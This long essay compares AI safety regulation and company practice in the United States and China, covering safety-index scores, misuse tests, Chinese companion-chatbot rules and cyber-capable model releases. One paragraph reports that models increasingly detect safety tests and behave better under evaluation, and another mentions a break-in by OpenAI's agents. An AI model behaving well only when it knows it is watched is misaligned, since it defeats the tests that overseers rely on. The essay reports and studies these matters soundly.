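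Open-weight and closed models had similar safety scores in three of the four subjects, but open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. The weak biology results for Chinese models may therefore be related to open release as well as nationality.

In a May 2026 update, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both can be true, because a model may refuse more dangerous requests and still pose a greater risk if it has become much more capable. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July, so some of the rise could come from changes in how it tests.

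Concordia, a Beijing consultancy and co-author of the Shanghai framework, benefits if companies and governments take frontier risks seriously, and it probably has to be careful about criticising Chinese authorities. Neither interest is an obvious reason for it to give two American companies its best results. Its findings are therefore more persuasive than CAISI's for comparing the two countries, although it is only one tester.

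### Why the results disagree

Small changes in a test can reverse the conclusion drawn from it. In a single assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared cautious about openly malicious requests but careless about writing exploits. A tester who had run only one of these tests could have reached either conclusion, depending on which test it was. The result also depends on which models are compared. GLM-5.2 handles biology questions more cautiously than its Chinese competitors but less cautiously than the American ones, so it looks good in a Chinese ranking and poor in an international one.

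Results also go out of date. DeepSeek's 94% describes models from 2025, and GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026. Together, the two results make the 94% a poor description of Chinese models as a group in late 2026. They don't show that Chinese companies in general have improved, because they come from different developers and different sets of requests.

Nearly every test also has the problem that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models almost never noticed tests at first, but within a few months did so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If American models were already noticing tests in 2025, comparisons from that year may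 have overstated their lead.

### Whether behaviour follows the rules

On political content, the models behave roughly as one would expect from the rules. China's binding rules concentrate on this subject, and in the 2025 tests DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did. The difference between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking also fits this pattern. I would call this moderately strong evidence, weakened because it all comes from one American agency with an interest in the result.

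Regulation matches the models' behavior much less closely on weapons and cyber attacks. In tests published in September 2025, the American models responded to only 8% of openly malicious requests. SB 53 can't have required them to refuse, because it took effect three months later. Federal law also can't explain why Grok's risk index for loss of control rose sharply while those of the GPT and Claude models stayed low.

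GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even though no binding Chinese rule explicitly covered frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, discussed this gap in an interview that ChinAI summarises. China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards, and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. The tests suggest that companies differ widely, which such loose rules allow.

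The results for R1-0528 are enough to show that strict content rules don't automatically protect a model against misuse. The test results as a whole are weak evidence that the lack of binding frontier rules makes Chinese models easier to misuse, because testers have examined only a handful of models and CAISI compared bare Chinese weights with filtered American services. Testers could get stronger evidence by asking the services run by Z.ai, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic the same political and dangerous questions in Chinese and English, then repeating the questions on open-weight models from both countries.

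## Other explanations for the difference

American AI companies score about one letter grade above Chinese ones in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and the leading American models refuse dangerous requests more reliably. A factor other than regulatory style can explain this gap only if it affects safety practice and differs between the two groups. Several factors meet both conditions, though most of them do not easily explain why xAI, an American company, received an F.

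### Distance from the frontier

American companies may score higher than Chinese ones because their models have usually been the strongest. A company has little reason to test how well its model plans a cyber attack if the model can't plan one. Companies with the strongest models would have encountered dangerous capabilities first and probably built tests and safeguards first, whatever their government required.

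The capability gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of K3's release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that, a month later, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Chinese models have not caught up equally in every subject. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 42.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, behind older Claude Opus and Grok models.

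If capability drives caution, Chinese companies should become careful about cyber attacks before other dangers. Some of their behaviour fits this prediction. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to work on its safeguards, and Moonshot has tried to curb cyber offence in its Kimi models. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits when government testers asked.

xAI doesn't fit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026. They put only three models above 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and two of the three were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A company that trains models on this scale has as much reason as its rivals to test them for danger, yet xAI received a D- for risk assessment.

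### Chips and money

American export controls limit Chinese access to the best AI chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Practitioners put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the international leaders. Several people argued that the controls harm safety, because a company short of computing power has less available for testing and is more likely to cut corners.

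The people making this argument also wanted the controls relaxed, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The argument is still plausible for tests that need a lot of computing power, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the Chinese companies also trail by 1.4 points in governance, which includes measures such as whistleblower policies that don't require chips. Wealth is also a poor predictor of the scores. Alibaba is a giant company with a D-, while Anthropic scores higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent businesses are far larger.

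If the chip shortage reduces testing, part of the gap is an effect of American law on Chinese companies, and it would be a mistake to attribute that part to Chinese regulation.

### Open weights

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, while American companies usually keep theirs closed. Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified GLM-5.3, according to Axios.

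Open release lowers Chinese models' results in misuse tests that leave out developers' filters. It also makes a good score harder to get on the index's indicator for protecting safeguards from retraining, but it probably raises Chinese companies' transparency scores. Openness can't explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published safety frameworks in June 2026, because Meta published one while it still distributed its open-weight Llama models. xAI scores below Z.ai even though it keeps its best models closed.

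Weak refusals can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help.

### Company age

The three companies with an F overall, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023, and the other six are older. Among the eight American and Chinese companies, whether a company was founded in 2023 or earlier accounts for 39% of the variance in scores, almost as much as country does (43%). A young company has had less time to hire safety staff, write policies and set up reporting channels.

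The pattern of older companies scoring higher is somewhat suspect, because such patterns are easy to find after looking at the scores. Anthropic, founded in 2021, also outscores much older companies. More importantly, age predicts the scores but doesn't explain the national gap, because each country has one company founded in 2023 and the rest are older. The four older American companies average 2.07 and the two older Chinese ones 0.88, a gap of 1.19 points, which is slightly wider than the overall gap of 1.04.

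### What founders believe

The pulp-mill study found that managers' attitudes predicted pollution better than jurisdiction did, and founders' beliefs may matter just as much in AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Differences like these would widen the gap between the countries.

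A founder can believe that AI is dangerous, or at least say so, and still run a company with little visible safety work. The clearest example is Elon Musk, who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year.

The evidence is also circular, because the institute's judgement of Mistral's leaders comes from the same exercise that produced Mistral's grade. The pulp researchers avoided this problem by rating managers before they analysed the pollution data, but nobody has done the same for AI companies.

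### Customers abroad

Foreign customers should narrow the gap if they demand more safety than the Chinese market does. Graylin and colleagues describe foreign demand as the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, because chatbots and other text services earn little at home. Start-ups that plan to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the Chinese state, since state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets.

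The evidence that foreign customers reward safety is weaker. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on European demand, reports that Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4. It also says that the American government's restrictions on Fable 5 in June made European companies worry about relying on American suppliers. Customers have good reason to switch for a lower price or a more secure supply, but in doing so they don't reward a Chinese developer for testing its model. A customer who downloads the weights may pay the developer nothing, which would give the customer even less influence over it.

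### Rules that follow practice

Company practice can also shape the rules. CSIS compared nine documents: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the European code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry already did became law.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and none of the newer bills includes its kill switch. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act started with a similar requirement and lost it after fierce opposition. It also lost its whistleblower protections.

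CSIS compared texts, so its finding doesn't prove that company practice caused the laws. A governor who worries about driving away business might reject strict bills whatever companies are doing. The laws also differ from what companies proposed. Anthropic's draft had nothing on protecting model weights from theft, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to address it. Illinois kept its compulsory audits. The finding is best read as limiting how much of the leading companies' conduct can be attributed to these laws, since those companies already had safety frameworks.

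The same problem arises in China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud arm helped draft the standard that officials use in filing. Siddiqui and colleagues list other ways companies in both countries influence policy, including testimony at hearings, staff who move between companies and government, and company frameworks that anticipate national rules. Chinese companies' influence is harder to trace than American lobbying. California publishes each version of a bill, so outsiders can see when legislators remove a duty, but much of the bargaining over a Chinese standard happens in committees.

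### Copying across borders

Comparisons of AI companies and their regulators face what social scientists call Galton's problem. In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs around the world because some societies might have copied a custom from others. Counting each society as separate evidence would then overstate the case.

Chinese companies have borrowed from American ones since the beginning. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories built their first large language models on Meta's Llama. Parts of the Chinese industry's safety pledge repeat the Seoul commitments word for word. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, one joint statement by scientists from the two countries named autonomous replication and the deception of regulators as red lines, and the later Shanghai framework covers similar dangers. Graylin and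 colleagues report that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi Jinping's comments on AI safety "could have been written by me" after Xi spoke in Shanghai in July 2026.

Regulators also borrow from one another. President Biden's 2023 order used a computing threshold to identify the most powerful models. Most American state bills later adopted that threshold, and European negotiators used it as a benchmark. CSIS calls the result "coevolution" and traces it partly to the people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California, then chaired a group that worked on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the European code and the report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

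Copying makes the two countries look more alike, which can hide the effect of a rule. Suppose a California law led American companies to test for biological risks, and Chinese companies copied the tests to reassure customers. There would be no difference between the countries, although the law had changed practice in both. Copying also means that eight companies don't count as eight independent cases. If five of them publish similar frameworks because they followed Anthropic's example, the frameworks are better evidence of Anthropic's influence than of the influence of American institutions.

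### European law and Mistral

European law applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, and covers more models than the American state laws. According to CSIS, the European law's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and Epoch AI counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds. The European definition of a serious incident includes a single death, while California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

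AI companies have responded differently to the European Union's code of practice. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the signatories of the full code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation. TechInformed noted that the list included no Chinese companies.

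Some of the safety practices that raise American companies' ratings may be a response to European Union rules. Several companies published fuller frameworks when American and European deadlines were both approaching, so the two influences are hard to separate. Signing the EU's code of practice doesn't reliably indicate good safety practice, since xAI accepted its safety chapter and scored below Meta, which refused the whole code.

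Chinese companies have also not signed a newer European code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had signed by August 2026. Chinese companies face a harder choice about whether to sign. Huxiu argues that a Chinese developer that signs and expands in Europe could provoke Chinese limits on sending its most advanced model weights abroad, while one that stays out faces higher compliance costs. This was a prediction, and China's later draft export controls, from October 2026, would exempt technology that a developer had already released as open source.

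Mistral looks like a good test of whether strict law makes companies careful. It operates under the legal system that is strictest of the three on frontier risks, yet it came last in the index, which counts against any simple claim that strict rules produce good scores.

But the EU's AI Act had hardly been enforced when the index's researchers finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Companies' duties began in August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). So the index shows how Mistral behaved under a strict law before the Commission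 could penalise companies for breaking it.

Enforcement has since begun. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright. The Commission did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A later edition of the index will be a fairer test of the law.

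European law also applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest scores. The gap between their scores and Mistral's low one shows that companies under the same law can behave very differently. Neither Mistral's score nor Anthropic's can show whether the law works.

### Two countries and too many differences

The United States and China differ in many ways besides how they regulate AI. The table lists the companies' July 2026 scores alongside some of these differences. Chip controls are the American limits on selling advanced chips, and common law is the English-derived legal tradition in which judges' past decisions bind later courts.

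| Company | Score | Filing before launch at home | One-party state | Common law | Under chip controls | Opens its best models | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2021 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2015 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2010 |
| Meta | 1.32 | No | No | Yes | No | Formerly | 2004 |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2023 |
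| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2019 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some | 2009 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2023 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | No | No | Some | 2023 |

The filing system, one-party rule, common law and chip controls each separate the American companies from the Chinese ones exactly as nationality does. Each would therefore account for the same 43% of the variance in the companies' scores, and the scores can't show which of the four matter.

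Grading more companies from the same two countries wouldn't show which explanation is right. With a hundred from each, researchers could measure the gap much more precisely, but all the Chinese companies would still have the same government and courts. Researchers need companies from more countries, or cases in which one factor changes while the others stay the same.

Adding only one country to the comparison can also mislead. Of those four national traits, Mistral shares only the absence of common law with the Chinese companies. One small French company is weak evidence that common-law courts make companies careful, perhaps through the threat of lawsuits. Lawsuits have put pressure on OpenAI, which gives the idea some support, but xAI contradicts it.

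The structure of the industry also differs between the countries. Siddiqui and colleagues took their American model documents from three established frontier companies but drew on a wider range of Chinese companies, because China's industry is more spread out. Three leaders that watch one another closely may settle on shared safety habits more easily than a dozen companies in a price war. This could help explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, although xAI had the same examples and followed them much less.

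### The case for institutions

Some of these supposed confounders may be ways in which institutions affect safety, which would weaken much of the case against an institutional explanation. China's preference for open weights is the best example. The Wire China reports that Xi urged the conference in his July speech to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, the researcher Kristy Loke argues that openness is a long-term state strategy, shaped partly by American sanctions since 2018.

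Whether to adjust for open weights when comparing the two countries depends on why companies release them. Adjusting would be a mistake if Chinese policy encourages companies to release their weights and open weights make models easier to misuse. A researcher who compared only open-weight models from the two countries would then remove this effect of the policy from the results and wrongly conclude that the policy had done no harm.

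Graylin's conversations with leaders of Chinese laboratories point to commercial reasons. The leaders said they had felt no government pressure to close their weights, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice. But allowing laboratories to release their weights is also a government policy. Officials could have objected to the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Tech Policy Press infers that they did not see it as an unacceptable risk. Commercial motives and state approval probably both matter, so it would be wrong to credit the state with all of the effect of open weights or with none of it.

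Institutions may also shape what companies think safety means. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious users, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A company that has spent years passing the Chinese tests might well come to see safety as compliance. Regulation would then partly explain what looks like a difference in founders' beliefs.

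This reply is convincing if institutions are defined broadly to include industrial policy, export controls and state ownership. It gives less support to the narrower claim that a country's style of regulating AI determines how safely its companies behave, because China could keep its filing system and stop encouraging open weights, or drop the filing system and keep encouraging them. The reply also explains little of the variation within a country, such as the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

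## Comparisons that come closer to cause

In a few recent cases, one factor differs while most others stay the same, which makes these cases better evidence of cause than ratings of companies. A Chinese rule on AI companions lets researchers compare behaviour before and after July 2026. One Chinese company has run similar companion apps at home and abroad since 2023. In 2026, companies in both countries found within months of each other that their models could break into computers.

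### A Chinese rule on AI companions

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a rule on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and romantic partners. It took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a guardian's consent before offering any other human-like service to a child under 14. They may not manipulate users' emotions or encourage dependence. They must show reminders after every two hours of continuous use, and they must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be at risk.

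A provider must also send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before it launches such a service or adds one to an existing product. It must send another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the provider has done this.

The rule repeats China's usual bans on political content, so it covers both child protection and censorship. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that Chinese regulation can count support for independent journalism among the "unsafe behaviours" that minors must not learn to imitate.

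The companies that run several of China's largest chatbots closed the affected features at about the time the rule took effect. The features let users create "agents", here meaning chatbots with a fixed personality or task.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | The CAC publishes a draft rule |
| 10 April 2026 | Five agencies issue the final rule |
| 26 June | Shanghai's internet regulator announces the removal of more than 14,000 agents |
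| 30 June | Tencent removes the companion feature from Yuanbao |
| 3–4 July | ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen tell users that their agents will close |
| 10 July | Qwen's date for closing human-like and user-made agents |
| 15 July | The rule takes effect, and Doubao and Qwen close their remaining agents |

The date for Tencent comes from Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). A Huxiu report two weeks later still described the closure as upcoming, so Tencent may have closed its agents in stages.

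This comparison holds many factors fixed, since ByteDance had the same owners, money, chips and government on 16 July as in June. If something other than the rule led it to change its product, that cause also had to appear at about the same time.

The companies said little about their reasons. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments" and that Qwen's mentioned "humanlike interactive agents", which is close to the wording of the rule. In an article carried by Huxiu, a ByteDance employee said the rule was the immediate cause, because compliance was very demanding and the risk too great. The employee was anonymous, but state media gave a similar account.

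The main rival explanation is financial. An internet analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. According to Huxiu, companions became much more expensive to run once they used voice and images as well as text. The founder of a failed companion start-up said that at most 30% of users interested in role play or emotional support returned the next day, and that few wanted to pay.

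These costs gave companies a reason to close their agents at some point, but they don't explain why three rivals did so within about two weeks of one another, just as a new rule took effect. The rule almost certainly prompted the closures. Cost is probably part of why the companies closed their agents instead of paying to make them comply.

The closures went further than the rule required. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter, found the final text generally easier for companies than the draft. The final text exempted tools such as tutors and work assistants, and dropped a requirement for a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. Doubao and Qwen closed their exempt agents too. The ByteDance employee explained that some users turned tools into partners, for instance by flirting with an agent meant for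 practising spoken English. Checking for this would have been very hard because ByteDance's platform already hosted more than 8 million custom chatbots by May 2024, according to ASPI.

The largest fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) according to Latham & Watkins, is too small to explain this much caution. But officials can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service, a far greater threat to an app with 345 million monthly users.

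MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, responded differently to the same rule. It told the reporters that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business. ByteDance and Alibaba could drop a side feature and protect their main chatbots, but MiniMax's app Xingye exists to provide companions, so removing them would have meant giving up the product.

The rule clearly changed what companies offered, but its effect on users' safety is less clear. ByteDance moved part of the service instead of ending it. Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), a Bloomberg report. That app, Maoxiang, was one of the three products in which inspectors had found labelling failures in April. A lawyer quoted on Huxiu said that separating companions from general tools was the cleanest way to comply, because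 the two fall under different rules. Separation may make age checks and reminders easier to enforce, but it doesn't by itself make a companion less addictive.

There is some evidence of better safeguards. Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbots gained many users from Doubao and Qwen after 15 July and began to require identity checks. The rule was meant to produce this kind of change, since a service can't keep minors away from virtual partners without knowing who its users are.

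The closures also hurt some of the people the rule was meant to protect. Huxiu describes a school student with a leg condition who had been bullied when she was younger and had talked to one agent for more than 200 days. Doubao's users could move some of their data to Maoxiang, but not the agent's memory of their conversations. Nobody has published figures on dependence, self-harm or loneliness from before and after the rule, so the balance of benefits and harms is unknown.

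A simple before-and-after comparison may also understate the effect of Chinese regulation, because officials were acting against companion apps long before July. In June 2025 Shanghai's regulator summoned the operators of the companion app Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors. Companies that had cleaned up their products by June 2026 would show little change in July.

### American limits on companion chatbots

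California regulated the same kind of product earlier and more lightly. Its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think it is human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The law doesn't prohibit virtual partners for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

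The largest change at an American companion company came before SB 243 took effect and went further than the law required. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it was also facing lawsuits over the suicides of young users.

Character.AI, the leading American companion service, ended up with a limit for minors at least as strict as China's, mainly under pressure from families, journalists and officials. But its limit covers only its own service, while the Chinese rule covers every provider in the country. Character.AI also kept its companions for adults, whereas adults in China lost the agents on several major chatbots.

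The American case is weaker evidence of what caused the change. Lawsuits, a federal inquiry into companion chatbots and the signing of SB 243 all came in the months before Character.AI's announcement, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison. The company may also have acted partly because it expected stricter laws.

Companies' published policies would have revealed little of this. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared six companion platforms, including the American apps Replika and Nomi and the Chinese apps Xingye, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao. All six claimed they would intervene against unlawful or inappropriate content. All except Nomi said they might delete content, close accounts and co-operate with the authorities. Only Maoxiang described who might review content, mentioning outside review companies. Zhumengdao's policies looked much like the others', although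 Shanghai's regulator had already summoned its operators.

### One company inside and outside China

MiniMax runs Xingye in China and a similar app, Talkie, abroad. Comparing the two follows the method of Kagan and Axelrad, who studied the same multinational in different countries. The two apps share the company's owners, founders and engineers, along with much of the product, but their users and markets differ as well as the rules.

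MiniMax first released a companion app called Glow in China in October 2022. According to KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom*, Chinese app stores removed it about six months later. Nobody gave an official reason, but many people at MiniMax blamed the app's loose moderation. A product manager said that 80% of Glow's users had created borderline or explicit sexual content with their characters. MiniMax launched Talkie abroad in June 2023 and Xingye in China that September.

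The clearest difference in safeguards was a language filter. The product manager told KrASIA that Xingye had to strictly block sensitive language to meet Chinese licensing requirements. A frustrated user who swore at a character would get the reply "stay positive". Talkie had fewer restrictions on what users could discuss and concentrated on markets with looser rules.

The Chinese requirement appears to have changed the product here, since the same company didn't install the filter where it didn't have to. But a stricter filter isn't always safer. Someone who swears at a chatbot late at night may be in distress, and "stay positive" is a poor answer. A human-like reply that acknowledged the distress and suggested help might do more good while breaking more of the filter's rules.

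Talkie later became stricter too. By late 2024 MiniMax was worried about a possible American ban, after Bloomberg reported that Chinese AI apps might face the same kind of scrutiny as TikTok. The company put more resources into Talkie's content controls, and employees said the app's answers on suggestive topics had become more restrained. No American law on AI companions was in force at the time, so fear of losing access to the market seems to have been enough to prompt the change.

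Commercial reasons could account for part of the difference between the apps. In a draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange, MiniMax reported that 73.1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. A company that depends on foreign customers has a strong reason to give them a more permissive product, whatever the rules. The product manager also said that people who came mainly for sexual content tended not to stay, which would give MiniMax a business reason to tighten Talkie. The evidence on both filters comes from employees talking to journalists, so it is less reliable than a test that sends the same messages to both apps.

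Many American manufacturers reportedly applied the stricter country's environmental standards everywhere, but MiniMax didn't do the same with its filter. It is probably much easier to switch a filter on in one country and off in another than to run factories with different equipment in each.

Such differences are likely to persist because the 2026 companion rule covers only services offered to the public inside China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the draft did not cover products aimed at users overseas either. The rule therefore requires MiniMax to provide a special mode for minors and parental controls in Xingye but not in Talkie.

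The rule may also push the riskiest products abroad. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told the reporters on Huxiu that the sensible strategy was to sell plain tools at home and emotional companionship overseas. Western countries already accounted for about 60% of spending in this market, according to a person at ByteDance's cloud business. One successful Chinese export, PolyBuzz, advertises free, private and unrestricted conversations with more than 20 million characters. If the rule encourages developers to move such products overseas, figures from China alone will make it look more successful than it is.

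Political content allows another comparison between versions of the same product. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with information operations, organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, which would normally count as safer behaviour. But the researchers also compared each model's response to harmless political claims with its response to claims critical of China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often with the China-critical claims. Compliance dropped by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

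Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. The researchers concluded that censorship partly explains why the Chinese companies appeared cautious. A copy of Kimi K3 run by another company wouldn't have this filter. Researchers could send the same 200 prompts to Moonshot's Chinese service, its overseas service and an independent host. Comparing the results would show how much of the refusal comes from the filter and how much from training, and whether the filter applies only in China.

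### Models that can break into computers

In 2026, Chinese and American companies faced much the same danger under different laws. In April, Anthropic judged that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It instead gave selected organisations access so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

No American rule directly required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. SB 53 makes a large developer follow its own safety framework, so Anthropic could have been legally bound to restrict the model if the framework called for it, but that commitment would still have been one Anthropic wrote itself.

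There is little sign of official pressure in April either, since the White House began to change course only after Anthropic's announcement. By the time of the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had decided on its own to offer the public Fable 5, a version of the newer Mythos model, so its caution in April was not a permanent refusal to sell models with such abilities.

Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. Describing a model as too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is, and serving only a few organisations saves computing power. These motives could have encouraged the restriction without being the main reason for it.

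Chinese models were not far behind. According to ASPI, a study published on 17 July by Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in offensive cyber ability by as little as four months, down from six to ten months a year earlier. On most of the tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but it lagged by about seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute worried that defenders would have only a short time to prepare before such abilities spread without safeguards.

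Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights from 14 to 28 August, apparently the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly attributed such a delay to safety. No published Chinese rule required it. TC260's third framework came out in September and the export-control proposal in October, after Z.ai had released the weights.

Private pressure is harder to rule out, because outsiders would probably never know if an official had telephoned to ask for a short delay. The closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to China's strongest models had begun in June, and Z.ai took part. But many people understood Xi Jinping's speech in July as support for open models. ASPI cautions that his broad slogan, "open source and openness", would still let Beijing keep the most advanced models closed. Z.ai therefore knew that officials were discussing limits but had no clear public instruction.

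Z.ai says it spent the two weeks testing the model and strengthening its controls. But only the refusals trained into the weights would remain in a downloaded copy, and a skilled user can remove those.

The delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the safeguards. Companies could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's monitored service to look for flaws in their own software, while attackers still had to use the same service. But two weeks is short compared with GLM-5.3's four-month lag behind the American frontier, and many organisations take more than two weeks to repair a known flaw. An independent test of the model on both 14 and 28 August would have shown whether its refusals had improved.

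Moonshot also delayed releasing the weights of Kimi K3, but it did not present the delay as a safety measure. It launched the model as a service on 17 July and said that it would release the weights and a technical report later. Two days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions, which ASPI attributes to the model's size, a shortage of computing power and heavy demand. So a gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights isn't in itself a sign of caution, and Z.ai's delay stands out mainly for the reason Z.ai gave.

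American and British testers found Kimi K3's cyber safeguards weak in July, although Moonshot could block requests on its servers, as it did for claims critical of China. By October, Moonshot was reportedly working to curb cyber offence in its Kimi models. It may have been responding to the July results, or it may have begun earlier and made slow progress.

### Capability or anticipation

One reading of these events is that companies in either country become more cautious as their models become more capable. The timing fits, since Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, and American testers judged GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the American frontier. If so, the reason Chinese companies hadn't delayed earlier open releases for safety is that those models weren't dangerous enough.

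Strong cyber abilities aren't enough to make a company hold back a model for safety reasons. Kimi K3 had them too, yet Moonshot cited no safety reason for holding back its weights. Z.ai and Moonshot are both young Chinese companies that release open models under the same rules, so they probably differed because of the companies themselves or because GLM-5.3 was more capable. Anthropic's response was also stronger than Z.ai's. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while Z.ai put GLM-5.3 on sale immediately and released the weights two weeks later, which it can't reverse.

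The other explanation is that both companies acted because they expected regulators to intervene. This is weak for Anthropic in April, when the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI and had shown little interest in restricting new models. Anthropic might still have feared consequences such as lawsuits and hurried legislation if criminals used its model in a major attack, but that fear is hard to separate from concern about the attack itself.

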